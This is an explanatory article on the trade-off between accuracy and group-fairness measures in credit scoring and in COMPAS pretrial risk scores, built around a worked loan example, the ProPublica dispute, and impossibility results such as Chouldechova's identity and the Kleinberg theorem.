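# Accuracy and Group Fairness in Credit and Crime Prediction: What the Use of Race, Gender and Age Changes

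## Risk scores, protected groups and measures of fairness

Group fairness is a set of statistical standards for judging how decisions affect different groups of people, such as women and men or black and white defendants. These standards matter most when an institution bases its decisions on predictions. A bank lends to applicants it expects to repay, and a judge may hold a defendant before trial because a score indicates a high risk of a new crime. Such predictions can be fairly accurate across a whole population and still be wrong more often, or in a more harmful way, for one group than for another. Evening out this difference usually means that the institution makes fewer correct predictions, earns less or prevents fewer crimes. Researchers call this the accuracy–fairness trade-off.

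Credit and criminal justice are the standard examples, and both have used statistics for decades. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, date the first statistical risk assessments for parole to the 1920s. Credit scoring followed in the 1950s, and Fair Isaac, now FICO, was a pioneer. In both fields, law or ethics restricts unequal treatment based on certain traits, called protected attributes, which are usually race, gender and age.

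### From records to a score

A risk score is based on past cases. A lender takes the files of past borrowers and fits a statistical model that relates the information in each file at the time of application to whether the borrower later repaid. The model then uses a new applicant's file to calculate a score that estimates the chance of repayment. Companies that build tools for courts do the same with criminal records and later arrests. Machine-learning researchers call this method supervised learning.

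The best-known credit score in the United States is the FICO score, which generally ranges from 300 to 850 and predicts how likely a person is to repay a debt as agreed. According to FICO (2026), 90% of the top US lenders use it. Payment history accounts for about 35% of the score, amounts owed for about 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and recent applications and the mix of credit types for 10% each. The score does not use race, gender, age, income or place of residence, though a lender may look at income separately.

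COMPAS is a risk and needs assessment that American criminal justice agencies use when deciding where to place offenders and how closely to supervise them. Courts also use it when deciding whom to release before trial. It has two main risk scales, one for any new offence and one for violent offences. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) by Northpointe, the tool's maker, each score is a decile from 1 to 10 that ranks a person against a norm group of other offenders, which each agency chooses. A person with a 4 is rated less risky than 60% of that group and riskier than 30% of it. Typically, 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as moderate and 8 to 10 as high.

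A COMPAS decile is a rank, and converting it into a probability requires outcome data. For people on probation in New York, the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) found re-arrest rates of 16.9% in the low-risk category, 32.7% in the medium and 53.8% in the high.

The inputs to the COMPAS score are partly in dispute. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. A 2018 *Science Advances* article counted 137 inputs. The maker of COMPAS, which now trades as equivant, objected to that count in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, writing that the vast majority of those items measure an offender's needs and are not used to predict risk.

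### From a score to a decision

To use a score to make decisions, someone must pick a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. In FICO's example, one lender offers its lowest interest rates above 730 and another only above 760. For a score R and threshold t, the decision D is 1 if R > t and 0 otherwise.

The right value of t depends on how bad each of the two kinds of mistake is. In an invented example, two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 loan applicants. The lender's score sorts them into four bands, and in both groups the score of each band equals the share of people in it who would repay. In the 0.9 band, for instance, nine in ten people from either group would repay.

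| Chance of repayment | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 400 |

In total, 700 people in group A and 500 in group B would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome, so the base rate is 70% for group A and 50% for group B.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 2 and a default costs it 3. A loan to someone with repayment chance p then earns an average of 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3, which is above zero only if p is above 0.6. A lender that cares only about profit therefore approves the top two bands and refuses the bottom two in both groups.

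Profit here is the lender's utility, meaning what the decision maker gains. Corbett-Davies and colleagues define utility for pretrial detention in much the same way. Let Y = 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, and D = 1 for detention. Their "immediate utility" is

E[Y·D] − c·E[D],

where E is the average over all defendants and c is the cost of detaining one person, in units of violent crime prevented. The first term is the crime that detention prevents and the second is the price of it. The best rule detains exactly those whose risk exceeds c. The lender's profit has the same form, since 5p − 3 equals 5(p − 0.6), with 0.6 in the place of c. The definition does simplify: every violent crime counts as equally costly, every detention too, and long-run effects stay out.

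### Counting right and wrong decisions

When the outcome and the decision are both yes-or-no, each person falls into one of four categories. The confusion matrix is a table of the number of people in each category. The matrix for the loan example, where Y = 1 means repayment and D = 1 means approval, is shown below.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positive) | 570 | 230 |
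| Approved, defaults (false positive) | 130 | 70 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negative) | 130 | 270 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (true negative) | 170 | 430 |

A real lender would not have the data in the bottom two rows, because it cannot observe whether someone it turned away would have repaid. In this example, those outcomes are assumed to be known.

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, calculated as true positives plus true negatives divided by the total number of people. It is 74% in group A, 66% in group B and 70% overall. Profit is 750 from group A and 250 from group B, for a total of 1,000.

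A lender's utility can change while its accuracy stays the same. If the lender in this example also approves the 0.5 band, half of those 500 people repay and half default. The lender makes as many correct decisions as it did by refusing them all, so accuracy stays at 70%. But each of these loans loses 0.5 on average, so profit drops from 1,000 to 750. Accuracy doesn't reflect this loss because it weights both kinds of mistake equally, whereas a default costs this lender more than a missed customer.

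Two other measures evaluate the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. The first is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The score in the loan example has an AUC of 0.76. DCJS reported 0.71 for the COMPAS recidivism scale and called that an acceptable level of accuracy.

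AUC depends only on the order in which the score ranks people. Halving every score in the loan example would leave the AUC unchanged, even though the predicted chances would then be badly wrong. The Brier score does reflect such errors. It is the average of (R − Y)², the squared gap between the predicted chance and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. The original scores in the example have a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.24 if everyone were given the overall repayment rate of 0.6.

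Both measures are worse for group B, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.76 for group A and a Brier score of 0.21 against 0.17. The predicted chances are exactly right for both groups by construction. The gap arises because group A has far more people in the 0.9 band, where the outcome is easy to predict. A gap in accuracy between groups is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a model handles one group's records badly.

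### Measures of group fairness

The common fairness measures all compare some rate across groups. They use only the decision or score, the outcome and the group, not the formula that produced the score, so an outsider can compute them even for a proprietary tool. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such measures "oblivious". Their drawback is that they don't show why the groups differ, which causal definitions of fairness try to account for.

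In the formulas below, P( … | … ) is the share of people meeting the condition after the bar who also meet the one before it. A is the person's group.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means equal rates of a given decision:

P(D = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a.

Approval rates in the loan example are far from equal, at 70% and 30%. Hardt and colleagues have two complaints about requiring equal rates. First, a lender could meet the requirement by picking good borrowers in one group and approving people more or less at random in the other, as long as the percentages match. This could happen without ill will if the lender had little data on the second group. Second, where base rates differ, the requirement rules out a perfect predictor. A lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 70% of group A and 50% of group B.

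Conditional statistical parity, a softer version of statistical parity, requires equal rates only among people who match on some legitimate factor. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions. Whether a decision rule meets this standard depends on which factors count as legitimate.

The four-fifths ratio takes the same approval rates and divides them instead of subtracting:

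P(D = 1 | A = lower-rate group) ÷ P(D = 1 | A = higher-rate group) ≥ 0.8.

In the example the ratio is 30/70, or 0.43. The 0.8 threshold comes from American employment law. Under guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) applies to hiring, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if the numbers are small. The guidelines cover discrimination by race, sex and ethnic group, but not age, and they apply to jobs, not loans or bail.

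The rule's official standing is uncertain even in employment. The EEOC's 2026 agenda listed the guidelines for rescission and projected that final action would come in November and take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The proposal then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would not change the underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Researchers will probably keep using the ratio regardless, because it is easy to compute.

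Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, brings in the outcome. It means equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a.

This measure of fairness requires that, among people who would repay, the same share gets a loan in each group. In the example, 570 of the 700 people in group A who would repay get a loan, a true positive rate of 81.4%. In group B the rate is 46% (230 of 500), so more than half of the people who would repay do not get a loan.

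Equalized odds adds the matching condition for people who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, for both y = 1 and y = 0.

With y = 0 the formula gives the false positive rate, which is 130/300, or 43.3%, in group A and 70/500, or 14%, in group B. Both halves of the equalized odds condition therefore fail. Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds allows the perfect predictor whatever the base rates. This is a large part of its appeal for Hardt and colleagues, because a lender can get closer to equalized odds by predicting better. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also use equal false positive rates alone as a condition, which they call predictive equality.

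The remaining two measures turn the condition around. They start from the decision or the score and look at what happened next. Predictive parity means that approvals are equally reliable:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a.

The positive predictive value is the share of approved applicants who repay. In group A, 570 of 700 approved applicants repay, or 81.4%. This equals the group's true positive rate only because the group has the same number of approvals and repayers, 700 each. In group B, 230 of 300 approved applicants repay, or 76.7%. The gap between the groups is much smaller on this measure than on the others.

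Calibration within groups applies the same idea to each score separately:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) is the same for every group a, at every score r.

Calibration within groups means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. The loan example meets this exactly, since seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome in both groups. It still misses predictive parity, because group A's approved applicants include more people from the 0.9 band. Some writers use the two names interchangeably, so it helps to check which formula a study uses. Overall calibration is a weaker property than calibration within groups. DCJS found that actual and expected re-arrest rates were close across the COMPAS deciles, but a score can pass that test for everyone together and still be too high for one group and too low for another.

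The single threshold at 0.6 gives these results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 70% | 50% |
| Approval rate | 70% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 81.4% | 46% |
| False positive rate | 43.3% | 14% |
| Positive predictive value | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 66% |
| Profit | 750 | 250 |

The lender in this example, which uses one accurate score and the same threshold for everybody, is fair by calibration but unfair by every other measure above. Each measure can also be met partially. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, describe a fairness score equal to the absolute difference between two groups' rates. On that scale, the example is 40 points from demographic parity and 35.4 points from equal opportunity. A lender could try to reduce either gap without closing it, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group.

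### What "positive" means

The word "positive" confuses readers who move between lending and crime prediction. The formula for false positives is the same in both, but loan applicants want a positive and defendants don't. In the loan example, a positive decision is an approval, so a false positive is someone who gets a loan and then defaults. In pretrial detention, a positive is a prediction of crime, which leads to jail, so a false positive is someone who is jailed but would not have committed a crime.

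So group B's low false positive rate does not benefit the group. Only 14% of its risky applicants are approved, compared with 43.3% of group A's. If the same two rates described detention, group A would have reason to complain. The best-known criticism of COMPAS is that its false positive rate is higher for black defendants than for white ones.

The switch also affects equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues wanted equal treatment for people who achieve an "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. When Y = 1 stands for violent crime, equal true positive rates instead protect people who go on to offend from unequal treatment. Equal false positive rates would protect the defendants who would not offend, as the idea intended.

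Even in lending, approval may not benefit the applicant. Wilms and Heitz point out that rates built from the confusion matrix treat a positive decision as equally beneficial whatever the outcome. Their counterexample is a medical treatment with severe side effects, which helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who does not. They separate the decision maker's utility from that of the person affected, which has its own value for each of the matrix's four cells. A loan that ends in default can leave the borrower with debts and a damaged credit record. If the cell for approved applicants who default gets a negative value, the 130 such applicants in group A and the 70 in group B count as harmed by the lender's decisions.

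## Why unequal base rates make the measures conflict

COMPAS became the standard example in this field in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as re-offending. Re-arrest is an imperfect record of crime, but Northpointe's own validation study used it too.

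The reporters treated a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction of re-arrest, so a false positive is a defendant who scored 5 or above but was not re-arrested. The rates below come from their counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Medium or high score | 58.8% | 34.8% |
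| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have received a low score.

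*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts Northpointe's reply that the right test is predictive parity, the last row, and that COMPAS passes it. Other critics of the investigation argued for calibration, which COMPAS also roughly satisfies by race. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to a defendant whom the tool wrongly classifies as a future criminal.

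Both sides were right about their own measure. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often people with that score are arrested again, and that rate is about the same for black and white defendants. But among defendants who will not reoffend, who care about their chance of getting a high score anyway, that chance is about twice as high for black defendants. ProPublica also ran a regression in which black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later re-arrest record. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the regression compares people with the same outcome and is therefore a more detailed version of the error-rate comparison.

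According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters mistakenly kept too many re-arrested people in their two-year dataset, which raised the overall re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This error affects the positive predictive values but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity at the centre of ProPublica's story remains. Northpointe's defence doesn't extend to sex. In ProPublica's analysis, 47.5% of women rated high risk re-offended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men.

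### Chouldechova's identity

The COMPAS numbers are not a coincidence. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The group has pN people with the outcome, so it has TPR × pN true positives, where TPR is the true positive rate. It has (1 − p)N people without the outcome, so it has FPR × (1 − p)N false positives. By the definition of the positive predictive value (PPV), there are also (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

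FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

In group A of the loan example, the false positive rate is (0.7/0.3) × (130/570) × 0.814 = 0.433. In group B, it is 1 × (70/230) × 0.46 = 0.14. Both match the rates in the earlier table.

Suppose two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate. On the right-hand side, only p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome, can still differ. If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, in the same proportion as the odds. A tool can then have any two of the three rates equal across groups, but not all three, unless it makes no false positives.

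In Broward County, the odds of re-arrest were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If the PPVs and true positive rates had been equal, the false positive rate would have been 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who re-offended.

The identity also lets us calculate the effect of removing the disparity. Suppose black defendants had the white false positive rate of 23.5% and kept their own PPV of 63%. Their true positive rate would then have to fall from 72% to about 38%, well below the 52% for white defendants, so the gap would move from people who don't re-offend to people who do.

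Chouldechova found large gaps in both error rates even at a cutoff stricter than a score of 5, which some critics considered too low for calling someone high-risk. The identity implies that some gap must exist at any cutoff where predictive parity holds.

Chouldechova also calculated how a harsher penalty for high scores would affect the two groups. Among defendants who would not re-offend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a medium or high score added a year in jail, black defendants who would not re-offend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not re-offend. She calls this disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. A tool that satisfies predictive parity can still cause it.

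### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies after someone has picked a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups, in the strict sense that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance in each group;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group;
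- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people who don't have the outcome.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Then

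(1 − p)x + p·y = p.

This equation describes a straight line for each base rate. If both balance conditions hold, the groups share the same x and y, so the point (x, y) must lie on both groups' lines. Lines for different base rates cross only at x = 0, y = 1, where everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

The loan example is calibrated, so each group lies on its own line. Repayers' scores average 0.757 in group A and 0.58 in group B, and defaulters' scores average 0.567 and 0.42. Group A's higher scores are correct as predictions, but borrowers who repay still look riskier, on average, if they are in group B.

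When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three, but is useless for telling people apart. The result holds however the scores are produced, whether by a judge or a computer, and even if they use group membership.

The conflict disappears if one condition is dropped. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with equalizing one error rate across groups, such as the false negative rate. If base rates are unequal, the other error rate will then differ between groups.

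Researchers in educational and employment testing had found similar conflicts by the 1970s. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) derive the main conflicts from a single equation. They compare demographic parity at every threshold, equalized odds at every threshold, and the rule that a given score means the same chance of the outcome in each group. When base rates differ, a useful score can satisfy two of these only if it predicts perfectly, and even then it fails demographic parity.

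Their broader theorem is that no finite set of fairness measures is enough to show that a model is fair. If the groups' data differ at all, some measure outside the set will show a gap, even when base rates are equal. That measure may not be one that anybody has a reason to care about, because the theorem guarantees only that it exists.

### What equal rates cost in accuracy

The results so far set one fairness measure against another. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, connect demographic parity to accuracy. They prove that if a rule satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the gap in base rates:

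error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

If 70% of a group would repay and the lender approves 60%, at least 10% of the group are people who would repay but are refused. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its approval rate and its base rate. Demographic parity gives both groups the same approval rate, which can't be close to both base rates if they are far apart.

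In the loan example the bound is 0.20. A lender with perfect foresight could reach it by approving 600 people in each group, which means refusing 100 good borrowers in group A and accepting 100 bad ones in group B.

The lender with the four-band score can't get close to that bound. Under demographic parity, its error rates for the two groups sum to at least 0.64. It can reach that sum by approving the top 60% of each group, which gives error rates of 0.30 and 0.34. But the sum is already 0.60 without any fairness requirement, because repayment is hard to predict. Demographic parity adds only 0.04, which lowers overall accuracy from 70% to 68%. The bound is just as loose for COMPAS, where the error rates for black and white defendants sum to 0.69 and the base-rate gap is 0.12.

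So the bound is a poor estimate of how much accuracy an ordinary lender loses under parity, but it shows that better data can never eliminate the loss. By contrast, a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, so any accuracy lost to equalized odds is due to imperfect prediction.

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, put a ceiling on accuracy in the imperfect case. For each group, let d be the largest difference between true and false positive rates that any classifier could achieve with the available data. If α is the overall base rate, a rule that satisfies equalized odds exactly has

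accuracy ≤ max(α, 1 − α) + min(α, 1 − α) × (the smaller of the two groups' d).

A rule with equal error rates can't do better in one group than it can in the other, so the less predictable group limits both. In the loan example, d is 0.38 for group A and 0.32 for group B, which caps accuracy at 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.32, or 72.8%. With its score, the lender can reach at most 68%. Group B's accuracy stays at 66%, but group A's drops from 74% to 70% because the lender has to make worse use of group A's scores than it could.

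If the rule is allowed to miss equalized odds by a small margin, the ceiling rises in proportion to that margin. For COMPAS data, with white defendants as one group and everyone else as the other, Zhong and Tandon estimate a ceiling of 69.5% under exact equalized odds, 72.3% with a 5-point tolerance and 80.1% with no constraint.

The true fall is probably smaller than the estimated one from 80.1% to 69.5%. The estimates come from small neural networks and are not very consistent with each other. The estimated d is 0.55 for all defendants together but only 0.31 and 0.34 within the groups. Pooling the groups can raise d a little, because group membership helps to predict re-arrest. But the share of defendants who are white differs by only about 8 percentage points between those who were re-arrested and those who were not, which is too little to explain a difference of 0.2 in d.

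### An accounting identity

The impossibility theorems show that a score can't satisfy several measures perfectly at once, but they don't give the size of the violations that remain. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives that size for any globally calibrated score, meaning one that is calibrated overall but not necessarily within each group.

Let R be the score and let G be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. The identity uses two sums:

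- Net miscalibration, C, compares the two groups' repayment rates at each score. It adds up the differences, with the most weight on scores that are common and that both groups share.
- Net error imbalance, B, compares the groups' average scores among repayers and again among defaulters, and adds up those two differences with similar weights.

Both sums are average covariances, where a covariance measures how far two quantities move together. C is the average covariance of Y and G among people with the same score, and B is the average covariance of R and G among people with the same outcome. A standard rule splits any covariance into a part within categories and a part between them. Splitting by score, and using the fact that global calibration means E[Y | R] = R, gives

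Cov(Y, G) = C + Cov(R, G).

Splitting the last term by outcome gives

Cov(R, G) = B + Cov(E[R | Y], E[G | Y]).

Let Δ be group A's share of repayers minus its share of defaulters. When the outcome is yes or no, Cov(Y, G) equals Var(Y) × Δ. For a calibrated score, the final covariance equals Var(R) × Δ. Therefore

B + C = (Var(Y) − Var(R)) × Δ = MSE × Δ.

The last step holds because the mean squared error (MSE) of a calibrated score, also known as its Brier score, is Var(Y) − Var(R).

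In the loan example, Var(Y) is 0.24 and Var(R) is 0.05, so the MSE is 0.19. Group A makes up 700 of the 1,200 repayers and 300 of the 800 defaulters, so Δ is 0.5833 − 0.375 = 0.2083. The right-hand side is 0.19 × 0.2083 = 0.0396. On the left, C is zero because the score is calibrated within each group. The difference for repayers is 0.177, which contributes 0.0258 when weighted by 0.1458. The difference for defaulters is 0.147, which contributes 0.0138 when weighted by 0.0938. The left-hand side is therefore also 0.0396.

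Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". The lender can't change Δ, which depends only on who repays. At a given accuracy, the lender can therefore reduce one kind of net unfairness only by increasing another. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows as a special case, since B and C can both be zero only if the MSE or Δ is zero.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS data without using race as an input. They trained four kinds of model on a growing number of features and recalibrated each one. The total fell along with the MSE, as the identity predicts. Since the identity is a theorem, this result mainly confirms that the estimates and the recalibration worked.

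In their other, more informative experiment, they applied fairness methods from two widely used software libraries and found that methods which reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. Most also lowered accuracy, so the total grew. When they penalised a model for unequal scores among people who re-offended, the gap among people who did not re-offend eventually reversed direction. The general pattern of one kind of unfairness replacing another also appeared in three other datasets, on income, credit and bank marketing.

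The sums in the identity are signed, so unfairness against one group can cancel unfairness against the other. A total of 0.04 could be 0.10 in one direction minus 0.06 in the other, and a more accurate model with a smaller total could still have larger individual gaps. The proof covers only a single protected attribute with two values. If the outcome has many values, such as the amount a borrower repays, a more accurate model can have a larger total.

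### Complements or a trade-off?

Elzayn and Goldin conclude from this identity that accuracy and fairness are best viewed as complements. This seems to conflict with the usual finding of a trade-off, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe as potentially large in Broward County. The two findings can both be true, as a comparison of three lenders with the same 2,000 applicants shows. The first lender gives everyone a score of 0.6 and approves them all, the second uses the four-band score with a threshold of 0.6, and the third knows in advance who will repay.

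| | Same score for all | Four-band score | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Mean squared error | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Net miscalibration (C) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Net error imbalance (B) | 0 | 0.0396 | 0 |
| Total (B + C) | 0.05 | 0.0396 | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0 | 35.4 points | 0 |
| Gap in approval rates | 0 | 40 points | 20 points |

From left to right, accuracy rises and the total falls, so in that sense the two are complements. But moving from the uniform score to the four-band score also opens a gap of 35.4 points in true positive rates. Someone who cares about equal opportunity would see that as a clear loss, despite the higher accuracy and smaller total. The total excludes demographic parity, which the lender with perfect foresight still fails by 20 points.

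Better information can improve a lender's accuracy and shrink the total at the same time. But if the lender's information is fixed and it already uses the most accurate rule, a fairness requirement that changes its decisions can't improve accuracy and may reduce it. Most measured trade-offs are of this second kind.

### Approximate fairness on several measures

Few institutions would insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined which combinations of rates are possible if the groups' rates may differ slightly. They took Chouldechova's identity, divided each rate into steps of one percentage point, and counted by computer the combinations that keep the gaps in false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less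 than 20 points. They found more when base rates were near 50% and when the PPV was high.

The identity shows why a high PPV reduces the conflict between the measures. Suppose the base rates are 70% and 50%, as in the loan example, and a much better score gives PPVs of 95% and 90% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. The false positive rates would then be 9.8% and 8.9%, so the groups would differ by no more than 5 percentage points on any of the three measures.

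Even the existing four-band score can meet this standard if the lender is selective enough. The lender could approve all 100 people in group B's top band and 140 of the 400 in group A's. Both groups would then have a PPV of 90% and a true positive rate of 18%, while the false positive rate would be 4.7% in group A and 2% in group B. But the lender would turn away 82% of good borrowers, and its profit would fall from 1,000 to 360.

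Bell and colleagues also looked for such selections in five real datasets, covering 16 prediction tasks. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates of men and women differ by 3.3 points, they found a suitable selection at every size they tried. For a diabetes dataset with a gap of 45 points between women and men, they found one only when selecting 5% to 10% of people. Other factors matter too. On a Ukrainian language exam, they found none at any size, although the base rates were only 6.4 points apart (4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys). Combining attributes, such as race and sex, makes the problem harder because the largest gap between the smaller groups is at least as big as before.

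These searches used the true outcomes to pick people, so they show that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it in advance. In COMPAS, for example, the base-rate gap of 12 points is well inside the range that Bell and colleagues consider favourable, yet the false positive rates are 21 points apart.

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts an existing model's output to come as close as possible to satisfying demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. In experiments, the method improved all three at once with little loss of performance, though small violations remained.

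## Separate thresholds for each group and the trade-off curve

A lender can equalize approval rates in many ways, including by drawing lots. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that, for either demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the method that sacrifices the least utility is to keep ranking people by risk and give each group its own threshold.

### Why the best rule uses thresholds

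Let p be the chance that a person has the outcome, given everything the decision maker knows about them. On average, each detention adds p to the court's utility and subtracts c, the burden of detaining someone. With no fairness requirement, the best rule therefore detains exactly the defendants with p above c, so two defendants with the same p get the same decision, whatever their group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give a general formula for this threshold. Suppose a correct yes is worth b₁ and a correct no is worth b₀, while a wrong yes costs c₁ and a wrong no costs c₀. Then yes is the better decision when

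p ≥ (b₀ + c₁) / (b₀ + b₁ + c₀ + c₁).

For the lender in the loan example, b₁ is 2, c₁ is 3 and the other two are zero, so the threshold is 0.6. If the benefits are zero and both mistakes are equally bad, the formula gives 0.5, the threshold that maximizes accuracy.

Now suppose the lender must approve 60% of each group. If it approves someone with a 0.5 chance of repaying and refuses someone in the same group with a 0.7 chance, swapping the two decisions raises profit without changing the approval rate. The lender can keep making such swaps until it approves the 60% of each group most likely to repay, which means using a separate threshold for each group. It can then compare the profit at different approval rates and choose the most profitable rate.

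The argument for equal false positive rates is longer, because a one-for-one swap would change the rate. Suppose a court detains 10 defendants with a 20% risk and releases 40 from the same group with an 80% risk. If it reverses both decisions, it frees 8 people who would not have offended but detains 8 others who also would not have, so the false positive rate stays the same. The court now prevents 32 crimes instead of 2 and detains 40 people instead of 10. Both numbers rise by 30, so utility rises for any c below 1. The court can improve any rule in this way until each group has a threshold.

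The proof assumes that no large block of people shares exactly the same risk. In the loan example, a threshold can fall inside a band, and the lender must then choose at random among people with the same score. The result still holds if the court tolerates a small gap in false positive rates, or if it can detain only a fixed number of people. Under conditional statistical parity, the best thresholds depend on the group and the legitimate factor, such as prior convictions.

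A single threshold could satisfy one of these measures only if the groups' risk distributions happened to give equal rates at that threshold, which is unlikely. So in practice, a decision maker that equalizes these rates with the least loss has to treat some equally risky people differently because of their group.

### Adjusting a finished score

Hardt and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for equal opportunity and equalized odds. The procedure is called post-processing because it changes only how the model's scores are turned into decisions, not the model itself. The lender needs each applicant's score and group, plus past data on how often people in each group repaid at each score.

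The procedure starts from a separate ROC curve for each group. This is the curve behind the AUC, with the true positive rate as its height. In the loan example the curves pass through these points:

| Bands approved | Group A: false positives, true positives | Group B: false positives, true positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 only | 13.3%, 51.4% | 2%, 18% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 43.3%, 81.4% | 14%, 46% |
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 | 76.7%, 95.7% | 44%, 76% |
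| All | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Straight lines join the points, because the lender can approve part of a band by drawing lots.

Equal opportunity requires the lender to choose a point at the same height on each group's curve. Both curves run from 0% to 100%, so such points always exist, and one threshold per group is enough.

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, but their curves may meet only at the corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. In the loan example, the curves also cross at a false positive rate of 8.75% and a true positive rate of 33.75%. A lender operating there would reject about two thirds of good borrowers and earn 600, compared with 1,000 under the single threshold.

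The lender can do better by using points below a curve, which it reaches by mixing two thresholds. It approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and flips a weighted coin for the people in between. With the right thresholds and weights, it can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal that represents random guessing. Equalized odds is then possible anywhere in the region under both curves. At each false positive rate, the upper edge of this region is the lower curve, so the highest true positive rate both groups can share is the highest one possible for the group that is harder to predict.

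In the loan example, the best point is a false positive rate of 44% and a true positive rate of 76%. Group B reaches it with an ordinary threshold. Group A could have a true positive rate of 81.7% at the same false positive rate, so the lender has to make worse decisions about group A to match. It could approve 600 people outright (all of the 0.9 band and 200 from the 0.7 band) and give each of the other 400 a 16% chance of a loan. These random approvals add 32 repayers and 32 defaulters, which brings group A to exactly 76% and 44%. The lender then rejects 84 of the 100 people left over from the 0.7 band and approves 16 of the 100 people in the 0.3 band, deliberately ignoring what it knows about who is more likely to repay.

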